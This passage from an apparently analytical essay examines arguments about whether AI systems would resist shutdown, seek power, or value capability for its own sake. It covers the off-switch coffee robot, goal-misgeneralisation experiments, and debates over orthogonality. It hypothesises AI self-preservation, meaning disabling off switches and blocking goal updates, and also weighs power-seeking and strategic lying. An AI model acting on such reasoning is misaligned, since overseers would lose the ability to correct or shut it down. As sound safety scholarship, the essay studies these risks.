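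If the designers instead define interference very broadly, the robot may become useless. Suppose it estimates a 1-in-500 chance that its tray will knock the switch as it passes. The expected penalty is 2, which is more than the coffee is worth, so the robot stays where it is. The penalty therefore has to cover the right actions as well as be large enough. Engineers may be able to do this, but it is harder than LeCun's comparison with brakes suggests.

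Russell prefers to change the robot's goal, and proposed in Scientific American that it should aim to satisfy human values while being uncertain what they are. Suppose the robot estimates a 90 per cent chance that fetching the coffee is good for its owner, with a value of 1, and a 10 per cent chance that it is harmful, with a value of −5. If the robot disables its switch and fetches the coffee, its expected utility is 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4. If it leaves the switch alone, and the owner knows which is true and uses the switch only to prevent harm, its expected utility is 0.9. The robot therefore has a reason to keep the switch working, even without a penalty.

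This depends on the owner knowing better than the robot. If the owner pressed the switch at random half the time, leaving the switch alone would be worth only 0.2, and the robot would do better to disable it. Russell's proposal also requires engineers to succeed in giving the robot this unusual goal. Still, the proposal shows that a competent planner need not resist its off switch.

LeCun next argued that people can correct a machine's objective when problems appear. He said that we educate children and pass laws to control companies, and that machines should be easier to correct because we can alter their objectives directly. He noted that Facebook had stopped maximizing clicks several years earlier. Russell replied that the Facebook example proved his own point, because the company had put the wrong objective into a system that reached billions of people. He said it was fortunate that the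 company could reset it. He thought fossil-fuel companies showed what happens when a powerful organization with a fixed objective, profit, resists correction.

LeCun accepted that nobody can predict all the effects of an objective and that designers must be able to update it. He doubted that they would accidentally build a system that was both dangerous and impossible to correct. But if the owner reprograms the coffee robot to fetch tea, it will deliver no coffee, which by its present goal is as bad as being switched off. A robot that has reason to disable its off switch therefore has the same reason to block the update. Facebook's click-maximizing system did not plan in this way, so the company's success in changing it is weak evidence about a system that does.

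LeCun also argued that instrumental goals are much weaker than built-in ones. Otherwise, he asked, why don't orangutans, which are not social animals, try to dominate? Russell did not answer this either. In an agent that maximizes expected utility, an instrumental goal is worth what it contributes to the final goal. Ensuring that it survives the errand is worth 0.01 to the coffee robot when the chance of a switch-off is 0.01, but 0.9 when the chance is 0.9. So LeCun is right that instrumental goals can be weak, and they may be weak most of the time, but they can become strong when circumstances change. An orangutan that lives alone may have little to gain from dominating others, and it cannot plan how to use power if it gets it.

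Late in the exchange, Russell said he was concerned about what would happen as systems became better at achieving fixed objectives. LeCun answered that the AI systems of the time could not deviate on their own from what they had learned. He said developers trained them to meet an objective, and the systems then carried out the task without regard to that objective. This description fits a program that labels photographs better than it fits today's AI agents, which make plans and change them when they meet obstacles. It is still a fair reminder that a system may score well on an objective without having that objective as its goal.

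Bengio thought the dispute was about whether people could handle the mismatch between a machine's objectives and their own values. He suggested that LeCun and Zador were content with a 99.9 per cent chance of success, whereas Russell thought the remaining risk too great. He also worried that as companies and machines became more powerful, misaligned objectives would do more damage and leave less time to react.

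### Why capability matters

Zador objected that killing people would hardly ever be a robot's best plan, because people would retaliate, perhaps with robots built to protect them. Russell replied that it was the best plan in the problem he had defined. Russell is right about that problem, but Zador's objection is a good one in the real world, and we can add the possibility of retaliation to the coffee example.

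Suppose again that the chance of a switch-off is 0.05 and the penalty is 0.02, so leaving the switch alone is worth 0.95. This time the robot may fail to disable the switch, and if it fails, people will notice and are certain to turn it off. If it succeeds half the time, trying is worth 0.5 − 0.02 = 0.48, so the robot leaves the switch alone. It does the same if it succeeds 90% of the time, when trying is worth 0.88. But if it succeeds 99% of the time, trying is worth 0.97, so it tries to disable the switch. Its final goal and the penalty are the same in all three cases, so its behavior changes only because its ability does.

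A weak system can have the same reason as a strong one to avoid being switched off, but no good way to act on it. Bostrom describes an AI that wants only to calculate the digits of pi and cooperates with people while that is the best way to get more digits. If it ever expects to get more digits by destroying people, its behaviour will "instantly take a sinister turn". He also thinks more intelligent agents are more likely to notice such reasons. So even if Pinker is right that intelligence does not create new desires, a more intelligent version of a well-behaved system could still behave badly.

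The philosophers Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne point out that countries often have conflicting goals without destroying one another, partly because each fears the damage the other could do. They doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves.

In *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, Tarsney (2025) reaches a similar view more formally. He thinks the claim that power is useful for most goals has some truth but often predicts little, because different goals call for different kinds of power. The claim predicts more when an agent has a good chance of gaining near-absolute power, the ability to bring about almost any outcome it likes. Most agents would find that attractive unless they were already doing very well without it or would lose a lot by trying to get it. If future AI systems instead exist alongside many others of similar strength, Tarsney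 expects the claim to predict relatively little about their behavior. Greater capability therefore strengthens the argument most when one system gets far ahead of everyone else.

### What the argument assumes

The argument applies to systems that choose actions by predicting their effects on the world. Responsible Intelligent Systems rightly excludes chess programs that consider only legal moves. A system might also act from trained habits, as a driver stops at a red light without working out the consequences. Such a system could be highly skilled without predicting whether being switched off would interfere with its task.

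The argument also assumes that goals last. A robot that wanted coffee today and would want something unrelated tomorrow would have little reason to collect money for tomorrow's errands. Omohundro answers that a robot with a goal for tomorrow will try to keep that goal, but this assumes that the goal it has today already concerns tomorrow. Many people do little to resist changes in their values, and Bostrom suggests that this is often because they do not know precisely what their values are. An AI with similarly vague goals might not defend them either.

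The argument also assumes that a system's goal leaves it a lot to do. The system calculating pi always has another digit to find, whereas the coffee robot has only one errand. Companies want AI systems to take on open-ended work, such as running a business at a profit, so this assumption is realistic for some systems. Designers could still divide such work into short tasks with limits on time and spending, though this would be somewhat less convenient.

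The most doubtful assumption is that competing values are weak. In *The shutdown problem*, the philosopher Elliott Thornley notes that many goals give an agent a reason to prevent shutdown, because doing so helps it achieve them. But an agent may have other goals that give it a stronger reason to accept shutdown. So in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, Thorstad (2026) asks defenders of the argument to say what goals they expect systems to have and how much weight each will carry. Tarsney notes that a strong enough aversion to seeking power could keep an agent from doing so even when power would serve its other goals.

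Cappelen and colleagues agree that an AI may want some power without wanting it enough to destroy humanity, just as a state may seek power while giving some weight to the welfare of foreigners. They add that how people treat an AI could matter as well as its values. If people kept destroying AI systems and replacing them with better models, a desire for survival would be more likely to lead to disaster. In the coffee example, *p* would be much higher. If the robot expects to be scrapped before it can deliver the coffee, an owner who scraps it on half its errands would need a penalty of more than 0.5 to keep it from disabling the switch, compared with just over 0.01 for an owner who scraps it on one errand in a hundred.

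## The view that a system may come to value its own capability for its own sake

A robot that disables its off switch to deliver coffee has no further use for power once the coffee has arrived. Some writers expect advanced AI, by contrast, to keep making itself more capable whether or not the extra capability helps with anything else. If they are right, giving an AI only modest tasks would not make it safe.

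People who say that an AI will want to become more intelligent can mean several things. They may mean that intelligence will help it with its task, or that its designers will reward it for exploring and gaining control. They may mean that training will accidentally turn a useful means into a goal. Or they may mean that wanting to think is part of being intelligent. These claims need different evidence, and people often defend one with evidence for another.

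### Self-improvement as a means

Omohundro and Bostrom claim only that intelligence will help a system achieve its goals. On their view, self-improvement is an instrumental goal, like acquiring money, and a system has reason to pursue it only as far as it serves those goals.

Suppose a system has a 0.6 chance of succeeding at its task if it starts now. If it first spends one period improving itself, its chance rises to 0.8, but it gives less weight to later success and multiplies the value of anything one period away by a discount factor *d*. Starting now is worth 0.6 and improving first is worth 0.8*d*, so improvement pays only if

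$$0.8\,d > 0.6, \quad\text{that is,}\quad d > 0.75$$

At *d* = 0.9, improving first is worth 0.72, so the system improves. At *d* = 0.7, it is worth 0.56, so the system starts work at once, even though it would do the job better if it improved first.

Suppose the system also places a value *v* on improvement itself, which it does not discount. At *d* = 0.7, improving first is worth 0.56 + *v*, so the system improves whenever *v* exceeds 0.04. Such a small value can change its choice because the options were already close. At *d* = 0.9, the system would improve even if *v* were zero, so an observer who saw it improve would learn nothing about its motive.

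The difference is easier to see when the task is nearly done. Suppose the chance of success has reached 0.97, and another round of improvement would cause no delay but would use computing power worth 0.04 to the system. The improvement can add at most 0.03 to the chance of success, so a system that wants capability only as a means will stop improving and finish the job. If *v* is 0.05, a system that also wants capability for its own sake will keep improving, even after the task is complete, because each further round still brings it 0.05 and uses computing power worth only 0.04.

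In real cases, it is harder to tell whether a system values capability for its own sake. A system that expects more tasks has an instrumental reason to improve itself, and so does a system whose task never ends, such as calculating the digits of pi. To find out, we would have to give the system a task that ends, convince it that nothing will follow, and see whether it still puts resources into capability it cannot use.

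### Rewarding curiosity and control

Engineers who use reinforcement learning sometimes reward a system for exploring or for gaining control over its surroundings. In this method, a program tries out actions, and training strengthens those that lead to reward, a number the designers define. If the only reward lies at the end of a long maze, the program may wander for a long time without getting any, which leaves training with nothing to strengthen. Designers therefore often add a reward for something that tends to help. A popular choice is curiosity, which they can measure by how badly the program predicted what it saw next. A program with this reward moves toward places it cannot yet predict well, and may find the exit on the way.

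Designers who care only about an end can still have good reason to reward a means to it. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Langosco, Koch and colleagues, 2021) cites earlier work on how programs with limited experience or computing power often earn more of the reward their designers care about if they train on a substitute for it. The substitute can also mislead them. For example, a program rewarded for curiosity may get stuck in front of a television that shows random pictures, because it never learns to predict the next one.

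Empowerment, a measure that Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005, is closer to capability itself. It measures how far an agent's actions determine the state it ends up in. For an agent in state *s* that can take *n* actions,

$$E_n(s) = \max_{p(a)} I(A; S')$$

where *A* is the sequence of *n* actions, *S′* is the resulting state, and *I* is the mutual information between them, the number of bits that knowing the actions would tell us about the result. The maximum is over all the ways in which the agent could choose its actions.

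If chance plays no part, empowerment is the base-2 logarithm of the number of states the agent can reach. A robot that can get to 8 places from the middle of a room has log₂ 8 = 3 bits of empowerment. In a corridor where it can get to only 2 places, it has 1 bit. If someone switches it off, it can reach only the state it is already in, and has 0 bits.

Having many possible outcomes gives the robot empowerment only if its choices affect which one occurs. Suppose it has eight buttons, each of which sends it to one of the eight places at random. It could end up in any of them, but its choice of button would make no difference, so its empowerment would be zero. Like Turner and colleagues' measure, empowerment treats power as having options, but it doesn't account for how good those options are for any goal.

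A robot that learned to want its own empowerment would have power, in the sense of options, as a final goal. It would leave the corridor for the room even if it needed nothing there. An owner who locked the doors to 6 of the 8 places would reduce its empowerment from 3 bits to 1, and one who switched it off would reduce it to 0, so human control would be bad for the robot whatever else it was doing. Designers can reduce this risk by making the empowerment reward much smaller than the task reward, or by phasing it out. They could also reward the robot for its owner's empowerment, so that shutting the owner in a corridor would lower its reward.

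Even so, the reward does not determine what the finished system values. Training shapes a program so that its behaviour earns reward, and different inner workings can produce the same behaviour. A program trained on a thousand mazes with a curiosity reward might have learned to value discovery, or only to try doors it hasn't opened out of habit.

### When training turns a means into an end

Training can also produce a system that pursues something nobody rewarded. In goal misgeneralisation, a system keeps its skill in a new setting but pursues a goal that matched the intended one only during training. Langosco and colleagues were the first to demonstrate this in experiments, one of which used Keys and Chests, a maze game that Matthew Barnett had suggested in 2019.

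The program, or agent, picks up a key by touching it. If it touches a chest while it has a key, the chest opens and the key disappears. The agent gets a reward for each chest it opens and none for keys, so keys are only a means to opening chests.

The training mazes had twice as many chests as keys. Chests were easy to find and every key could open one, so it made sense to collect every key. The researchers then tested the agent in mazes with twice as many keys as chests, so half the keys were useless. The agent still moved around competently, but it routinely went out of its way to collect all the keys before opening the last chest. This earned no extra reward and delayed the reward that was available. Occasionally the agent spent the rest of the game trying to collect the pictures of keys in the corner of the screen, which showed how many keys it already had.

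Langosco and colleagues suggest that the agent learned to collect as many keys as possible and sometimes visit chests. They expect training to favour a substitute goal when it is simpler than the intended one or gives more frequent signs of progress. They compare this with human evolution, which selected for reproduction but produced people who care more about food and love than about how many descendants they have.

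They also acknowledge that other goals might explain what their agents did. In this case the agent had never seen a surplus of keys, so it might have acted as if more chests would turn up. That would be a mistaken belief about chests rather than a final goal of having keys. It might also have had a habit of moving towards keys, which would not involve a goal.

To separate goals from habits more formally, the researchers calculated how likely it was that a program in a small grid world was heading for a goal rather than following a fixed routine. The probability was 0.9999 for a program that went to the place where its target had been during training, but only about 0.07 for one that had memorized a single route and got stuck when it started from a different place. The calculation quickly becomes impractical in larger environments, and the researchers did not apply it to Keys and Chests.

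Another of their experiments suggests that a system may not have a single goal. They trained an agent on CoinRun, a game about running through obstacles to reach a coin, and always put the coin beside a wall at the right-hand end. When they moved the coin, the agent usually ignored it and ran to the end. The part of the network that estimates future reward had apparently learned to value the wall, since it gave its highest values to positions beside it. But the part that chooses moves had apparently learned to go right, because when the researchers made the wall passable, the agent went straight through it all 114 times it got there.

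*Goal Misgeneralization* (2022), by Rohin Shah and colleagues, describes agents that moved around a grid collecting apples and could pick up shields as a means of protection against monsters. An agent trained only on 25-step games, which had hardly ever seen a grid without monsters, collected more shields and fewer apples in 200-step games than one trained on long games. An agent trained on 100-step games had seen grids without monsters, and it behaved almost exactly like the one trained on long games.

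A system can also confuse means with ends when it learns goals from people. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) gives the example of Alice, who might choose vegetables over ice cream because they are good for her. A system that learns from her choices may conclude that she wants vegetables for their own sake, mistaking their value, which includes the good health they lead to, for a reward in itself. The paper constructs a simple case in which even slight confusion of this kind makes a system perform very badly when judged by the person's real goals.

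An example with keys and chests shows how a slight error could do so much damage. Suppose a system correctly learns a reward of 1 for opening a chest, but also wrongly learns a reward of 0.05 for every step on which it has a key. It is beside the only chest and has one key, which opening the chest would use up. If it discounts each further step by 10 per cent, keeping the key for ever is worth 0.05/0.1 = 0.5, so it opens the chest. If it discounts each step by only 1 per cent, keeping the key is worth 0.05/0.01 = 5, so it never opens the chest. The same error has a larger effect in the second case because the system gives more weight to later rewards.

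More varied training often helps. In CoinRun, placing the coin randomly in just 2 per cent of the training levels greatly reduced the problem. In *Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret*, Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2025) found the problem harder to fix in their own version of Keys and Chests. Most of their training mazes had 3 keys and 10 chests, and the rest had 10 keys and 3 chests. With standard training, the agents kept collecting too many keys unless at least about 10 per cent of the mazes had more keys than chests.

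According to their theory, a few such mazes may not be enough. If scores run from 0 to 1 and only one maze in a thousand separates the two goals, an agent with the wrong goal loses at most 0.001 from its average score. Training that gets within 0.001 of the best possible average can therefore leave the wrong goal in place.

Abdel Sadek and colleagues also tested methods that choose mazes by regret, the gap between the agent's score and the best possible score. An agent that hoards keys has high regret in mazes full of spare ones, so these methods give it more practice there. The most advanced version worked even when only one maze in 100,000 came from the group with spare keys, but the researchers had to supply the best possible scores. When it had to estimate those scores from the agent's own attempts, it did worse than standard training in Keys and Chests.

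Evidence from language models is less direct. *Self-Modeling Interventions can Modulate Emergent Misalignment* (2026) relates these experiments to emergent misalignment, in which further training on a narrow subject, such as harmful advice, makes a model misbehave much more widely. This shows that training can spread unwanted behaviour far beyond the examples, but the behaviour is not a wish for more capability. A closer equivalent of Keys and Chests would train a language-model agent on tasks where it always runs short of computing power, then give it more than it could use and test whether it kept requesting more.

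### Nick Land's "will-to-think"

Nick Land, a British philosopher whose blog also promoted the anti-democratic movement neoreaction, makes the much bolder claim that wanting more intelligence is part of intelligence itself, and that any sufficiently advanced mind will want it. In *Against Orthogonality* (2013), he starts from Omohundro's drives, such as survival and gaining resources, and says they "exhaust the domain of real purposes".

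His reason is that nature has never produced a final value except by "hypertrophy of an instrumental value", the overgrowth of something that began as a means. He adds that it is hopeless to look for purposes outside nature. In his 2017 blog post *Of Machines and Monkeys*, Malcolm Pollack finds the historical claim plausible but calls the rejection of purposes outside nature a statement of faith.

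Even if Land is right about both, his conclusion does not follow. Hunger kept our ancestors alive, and some people now devote their lives to fine cooking. Their love of food may have grown out of a means of survival, but it is now an end in itself, which they may pursue at the expense of their health. Evolution turned many means into different ends, and a love of knowledge is only one of them. Land's history therefore makes it more believable that an AI could acquire an unexpected final goal, as the key-collecting agent may have done, but it gives little reason to expect every AI to acquire the same one.

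In *Will-to-Think*, Land argues that no mind thinks unless something moves it to, so a mind with no desire to think could never become intelligent. He concludes that intelligence must be a value for itself. But a mind can also be moved to think by a desire for something else. Jessica Taylor, an AI researcher, quotes an example in *The Obliqueness Thesis* from Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early and prominent writer on AI risk, in which aliens credibly offer us a million dollars for every paper clip we make. We would have no special difficulty working out how to make a great many. We would think hard about wire and factories because we wanted the money, and a machine that wanted paper clips could think just as hard about the same things.

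Land also adapts a thought experiment in which Gandhi refuses a pill that would make him want to kill. In Land's version, the pill would make Gandhi vastly more intelligent but might change his values in ways he cannot foresee. For Land, the choice depends on whether Gandhi trusts anything more than intelligence to guide him to do the right thing. Land thinks refusing is self-defeating, because Gandhi would have to think to defend his refusal.

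Gandhi could defend his choice about the pill with a simple calculation. Suppose he expects to save 100 lives without the pill, 300 with it if his values survive, and none if they don't. If the pill has a probability *q* of destroying his values, he can expect to save 300(1 − *q*) lives by taking it. He should take it if *q* is less than two-thirds and refuse if it is more. He uses his intelligence to work this out, but he judges the outcomes by his present concern for human life. He could also look for a safer way to become more intelligent, an option Land leaves out.

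Land ends by asking who would win a contest between minds that limit their own thinking and minds that do not. This is a better argument, because it requires only that systems that love intelligence will beat the others, not that every intelligent system loves intelligence.

### Would competition favour systems that want intelligence?

*No Strong Orthogonality From Selection Pressure*, a 2026 essay by the pseudonymous writer lumpenspace, develops Land's argument about competition. It claims that, among systems that improve themselves and compete, goals that involve intelligence and keeping options open have "a systematic Darwinian advantage". Lumpenspace accepts that a brilliant machine devoted to paper clips is possible, and doesn't expect intelligence to make machines kind.

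The supposed advantage of valuing capability for its own sake is avoiding the work of preserving a narrow goal. A machine whose goal is to make paper clips has to keep track of what counts as one as its understanding of physics changes. It has to reject changes to itself that would make it more adaptable but less focused on paper clips. It also has to compete with machines that don't have to do either.

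Diverting even a small share of resources from growth could matter in the long run. Suppose machines that value intelligence for its own sake and machines that value paper clips begin with equal resources. The first group reinvests everything and grows by 10 per cent a year. The second grows by 9 per cent because it uses some of its resources to make paper clips and protect its goal. After 100 years, the first group has about 2.5 times as much as the second, and after 1,000 years, over 9,000 times as much. The first group then has nearly all the resources, although no machine has changed its goal.

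But a patient paper-clip maker could also reinvest everything and make its paper clips only after its rivals were gone. An investor who loves money and one who is saving to build a hospital may hold the same shares for thirty years, and competition cannot favour either while they behave alike. Lumpenspace concedes that a machine can pursue knowledge and computing power without valuing them for themselves, but replies that the machine's goals must survive changes in its understanding and unexpected events. That may be hard, but it isn't obviously harder for a more capable machine, since remembering what a paper clip is should take a shrinking share of its resources as it grows.

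A machine that values intelligence for its own sake will also sometimes devote resources to improvements that bring it no other benefit, and in a close contest this waste puts it at a disadvantage. If such machines put so much into intelligence that they grow by only 8 per cent a year, the patient paper-clip makers will overtake them. Competition favours machines that improve themselves only as far as the improvement brings other benefits, which is what Omohundro and Bostrom would expect of a machine that treats improvement as a means.

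Lumpenspace thinks intelligence is nearly always an advantage because it helps in every environment, whereas a claw helps in only a few. A commenter on the essay replied that ants are enormously successful without much intelligence. The commenter suggested that huge numbers of simple AI programs might do better than a few very intelligent ones, since they could copy themselves using few resources and take useful tricks from their competitors. Lumpenspace answered that ants are not competing with us for control of the future, and that we could change their surroundings faster than they could adapt. That is a fair answer about ants, but programs that change as quickly as the commenter imagines might adapt in time.

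In the essay, lumpenspace also infers from human history that goals become broader as intelligence increases, since an old urge to explore the next valley has grown into a wish to map the universe. Many human goals have broadened, but in a wide variety of directions. Humans built the Large Hadron Collider but also Las Vegas, which the essay itself mentions as a sign of how much of our older nature remains.

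The objection that Lumpenspace calls "the real crux" is that a machine with a foolish goal might gain control of the world and then stop anyone from competing with it. Lumpenspace answers that permanent control would be a very hard problem, since the machine would have to watch for new threats and keep its own copies in line. That is a good reason to expect the machine to stay intelligent, but it could do all this just to make more paper clips. The selection argument needs many rivals and a long contest, and an early winner would end it.

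Lumpenspace says what evidence would count against the argument. Examples include AI models that become much more capable while keeping exactly the goals they were trained on, and agents with narrow goals that regularly beat intelligence-seeking agents in complex environments. Researchers could test the second in simulations. The simulations would need to include agents that treat intelligence only as a means, because if intelligence-seeking agents merely beat agents that neglect intelligence, that would not show that valuing it for its own sake is an advantage.

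### Goals that change without becoming the same

Taylor agrees with Land that goals and intelligence are not independent, but she does not think that all intelligent systems end up with the same goal. She could find no precise statement of that view in Land, so she formulated the Diagonality Thesis, which says that final goals converge as intelligence increases. Her main objection to it is that the standard theory of rational choice does not specify an agent's utilities, so two perfectly rational agents could want different things. They could also go on disagreeing about questions that no evidence can settle.

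Taylor also rejects what Yudkowsky calls the strong form of the orthogonality thesis, which says that building an intelligent agent with a particular goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. She replies that an agent has to express its goal in terms of what it thinks exists, and that learning changes what it thinks exists. She suggests that paper clips are a natural thing to care about at roughly the human level of intelligence, but that a much more intelligent agent might find the category awkward.

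Omohundro's chess robot could run into a similar problem. Its goal is to win as many games as possible against good players. Once it is intelligent enough to copy itself, it has to decide whether a copy counts as a good player and whether beating one counts as a win. The original goal may not answer these questions, because they could not arise when the designers wrote it. Whatever the robot decides, its greater intelligence will have made its goal more definite.

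Taylor argues that increasing intelligence tends to change values without making them all converge, a view she calls the Obliqueness Thesis. She compares influencing the future to steering a boat in a current, where it is a mistake either to ignore the current or to stop steering. She roughly guesses that values lie only 3 degrees from Land's diagonal, though she admits that it is unclear what question she is answering.

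The chess robot's problem supports her main claim better than it supports that guess. The robot might count games against copies, and then it would probably fill its computers with weak opponents that barely qualify as good players. Or it might not count them and look for people to play. Neither decision makes it want intelligence for its own sake, and the argument from changing concepts doesn't make that result more likely than any other.

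Wei Dai replied to Taylor's post that he doubted her view made much practical difference. If advanced AI systems can end up with different values, only some of which we could accept, then which values they get matters as much as ever. He thought this put her much closer to Yudkowsky than to Land. On Land's view, designers could at most delay an outcome that is the same for every system, while on Taylor's they can still affect the outcome but have to plan for a system whose goals may change as it learns.

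## The view that an intelligence broad enough to be dangerous could question its goals

A system might also change its goals because it comes to see that they are bad. People sometimes give up a project after deciding that it is foolish or cruel, and a machine with a broad enough intelligence might do the same. The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, think the usual argument for AI risk overlooks this. The machine in that argument can think about anything that might help it win a game, including robbery and murder, but apparently never about whether winning justifies murder.

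### One argument, two kinds of intelligence

Müller and Cannon reconstruct the argument as two premises and a conclusion:

1. AI that is much more intelligent than people is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goal.
3. Therefore such an AI could bring about human extinction.

The first premise is what they call the singularity claim, and the second is Bostrom's orthogonality thesis. They think both are true, but only if "intelligence" means something different in each. In the singularity claim, the word means general intelligence, the kind humans have, but more of it. Bostrom defines a superintelligence as an intellect that far outperforms people in virtually every field of interest, presumably including ethics. In the orthogonality thesis, the word means instrumental intelligence, or skill at finding means to goals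 that are taken as given.

An argument that changes the meaning of a word partway through does not prove its conclusion. The argument for AI risk would have this flaw if "intelligence" meant general intelligence in one premise and instrumental intelligence in another. One could answer that general intelligence includes instrumental intelligence, so a machine with general intelligence would have both. Müller and Cannon reply that the orthogonality thesis would then hold for only part of the machine's intelligence, and the rest might still change the machine's goals.

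If "intelligence" means general intelligence in both premises, they think the second premise looks false. A person brought up to count grains of sand could come to think it a waste of a life, and a mind far better than ours should be able to do the same. They say that anyone who denies this must hold that a superintelligent AI could not reflect on its goals, would not reflect on them, would never revise them, or would revise them but not act on the new ones. They find all four implausible because people do sometimes reflect on their goals, revise them and act accordingly. But this shows only that a general intelligence can revise a foolish goal. The orthogonality thesis is a claim about what is possible, so it requires only that a general intelligence could also keep such a goal.

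If "intelligence" means instrumental intelligence in both premises, Müller and Cannon doubt that the AI would be dangerous. AlphaGo, a program by the AI company DeepMind, plays the board game Go better than any person but, like Stockfish, processes only information about its game. To become a threat, it would have to step outside its "frame", the set of things it treats as relevant. Müller and Cannon consider this ability a mark of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a young child, for example, may decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it and let the child win, or may stop playing because something more important has come up.

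### What a Go-playing superintelligence could think

Müller and Cannon illustrate the two kinds of intelligence with a foot soldier and a general. The soldier looks for good ways to carry out an order. He may think hard about staying alive, but the task stays the same. The general has to keep working out what the problem is as the battle changes, and she may decide to lose a battle to win the war. A machine that could take over the world would need her breadth of view, yet the risk argument depends on the machine treating its goal as the soldier treats an order.

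A robot whose goal is to deliver coffee can realise that it will deliver nothing if someone switches it off. Proponents of this view ask why it could not also realise that its goal is a poor one. They think any line between the two thoughts is arbitrary.

They imagine "AlphaGo+++", a superintelligent Go player, and list fourteen thoughts it might have. Writers on AI risk allow it only four of these: that it could rob a bank and bribe its opponent, that it cannot win if it is turned off, that its chances improve the more it dominates the world, and that it should kill all humans because that would help it win.

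The other ten are supposedly out of its reach. Four are about right and wrong in general: that it is responsible for its actions, that keeping a promise is better than breaking it, that winning by superior play is more honourable than winning by bribery, and that killing all humans is bad, other things being equal. Two are about harm: that stabbing someone hurts them and should therefore be avoided, and that world domination may cause suffering and violate rights. The remaining four compare goals: that some things matter more than winning at Go, that some goals are better than others, that consistent goals are better than inconsistent ones, and that more overall utility is better than less.

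Some of these thoughts are largely factual. A machine that did not know that stabbing hurts people, or that people resent broken promises, would plan poorly, and writers on AI risk can accept that a dangerous machine would know such things. Judgements, such as the thought that something matters more than Go, are harder cases.

The general is a less helpful example than Müller and Cannon suppose. She gives up the battle because she still wants to win the war, so her broad view serves a final goal that she never questions. Some generals do ask whether their war is just, but to answer they need a standard other than victory. The general-purpose models that tried to hack Stockfish also went outside the game, apparently to win.

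### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021) argues in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* that the risk argument needs only instrumental intelligence. He accepts that a superintelligent AI could reflect on its goals, since by definition it could do any kind of thinking that people can. He also accepts that it would act on any new goal it adopted, because AI researchers use "goal" to mean whatever a system acts to achieve. He is unsure how often it would reflect. People reflect on their lives more than other animals do, so a more intelligent machine might reflect even more, but this could depend on its design.

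His main claim is that reflection would rarely lead an AI to change its final goal because, like Omohundro's chess robot, it would judge the change by the goal it already has. If an AI whose goal is to make as many paper clips as possible considers whether it would be better to protect ecosystems, "better" still means more paper clips.

Häggström answers the list of fourteen thoughts by distinguishing two meanings of "accessible". A thought may be accessible because the AI can consider it, or because the AI can also conclude that it is true. A superintelligent AI can consider any thought that we can, but greater intelligence can make an AI less likely to accept a thought. His example is the thought that the moon is made of green cheese, which an intelligent agent will reject because it is false.

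He then argues that "killing all humans has negative utility, everything else being equal" is also false from the Go player's point of view. Such a machine's utility is the number of games it wins, so killing everyone has zero utility if it leaves that number unchanged.

This works only if "utility" means utility for the machine, and Müller and Cannon clearly meant something more general. Häggström tries other meanings. The machine could agree that killing everyone would violate the Ten Commandments, or that it would reduce the world's total pleasure minus suffering. But this would give it no reason to act differently, because its goal is to win at Go.

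A critic could object that his reasoning would protect any mistake. An agent that believed the sky was green would expect any future self that believed it was blue to be wrong, so it would refuse to change its mind. Arbital's *Orthogonality Thesis*, an encyclopedia article that defends Bostrom's view, answers that beliefs and goals differ in this respect. An agent that thinks the sky is probably green can still look up, and by its own rules for learning it should believe what it sees. Nothing a paper-clip maker could observe would give it a reason, by its own standard, to want something else. This explains well why intelligence might correct an agent's beliefs but leave its goals unchanged.

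Häggström is less convincing about people. He suggests that our goals are flexible because we are confused about what we want, and he compares a machine that keeps its goal to a drug addict who robs his mother to pay for heroin. But many addicts wish they did not want the drug, and some give it up. A person can want several things at once, including to be a different kind of person, and can use some of these wants to judge the rest.

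The biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked Häggström why the paper-clip maker could not discover, by some more fundamental measure, that ecosystems matter more. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had the goal of simply maximising paper clips. Its goal would have been to make paper clips until it found something worthier. He has since admitted that this answer is somewhat circular, because it assumes that an intelligent machine can have a stable final goal, which is part of what he is trying to defend.

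### Threats, promises and other reasons to change a goal

Häggström allows that even a paper-clip maker would sometimes change its goal. In his example, a more powerful AI that wants to protect ecosystems captures the paper-clip maker, can read its code, and orders it to adopt the same goal. If it refuses, the captor will smash it and destroy every paper clip it finds. If it obeys, the captor will build and maintain a heap of 10¹⁷ paper clips. The paper-clip maker works out that obeying would lead to more paper clips, so it rewrites its goal.

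It would obey only if it found the threat credible. Suppose that it could make 10²⁰ paper clips if the captor were bluffing and none if it were not, and that it trusts the captor to build the heap. If *q* is the probability of a bluff, it should obey when

$$10^{17} > q \times 10^{20}, \quad\text{that is,}\quad q < 0.001$$

If the AI thinks there is even a 1 per cent chance that the threat is a bluff, it will refuse. Häggström adds that the example assumes one of the two classical theories of rational choice. Under functional decision theory, a newer and disputed alternative, the AI might refuse even if it were sure the threat was real, because others have less reason to blackmail an agent known to resist.

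Häggström had earlier studied a wider class of such cases with the economist James Miller and the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy. Their 2020 paper, *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis*, gives three conditions that probably cover most of these cases. The AI must expect that changing its goal would serve the old goal better, it must care how other agents will treat it, and those agents must be able to see at least part of its goal.

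Promises are the simplest case. Suppose Alice can help an AI make 10 paper clips, and the AI promises her 3 of them in return. Once she has helped, the AI would do better to keep all 10, so she expects it to break its promise and does not help. Now suppose the AI visibly changes its goal so that breaking a promise is as bad as losing 5 paper clips. It would then end up with 7 by keeping its word and the equivalent of 5 by breaking it. Alice can now trust it, and the AI gets 7 paper clips instead of none.

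An AI could also change its goals in less welcome ways. If it had to split 100 dollars with someone, it could give itself an extreme aversion to getting less than 80, so that the other party gives in. But two AIs with this aversion would both get nothing.

An AI might also avoid becoming too honest. Miller and colleagues imagine an AI defending a castle that is equally likely to be strong or weak. If its enemies know the castle is weak, they will destroy it, and we can suppose the AI then loses 100. If they know it is strong, they will go away. If they cannot tell, they will raid the fields, and the AI will lose 10. An AI that is unable to lie will announce that its castle is strong whenever that is true, so its enemies can infer from silence that the castle is weak, and it loses 50 on average. If everyone knows the AI might lie, its enemies can never tell which kind of castle it has, so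 it always loses 10.

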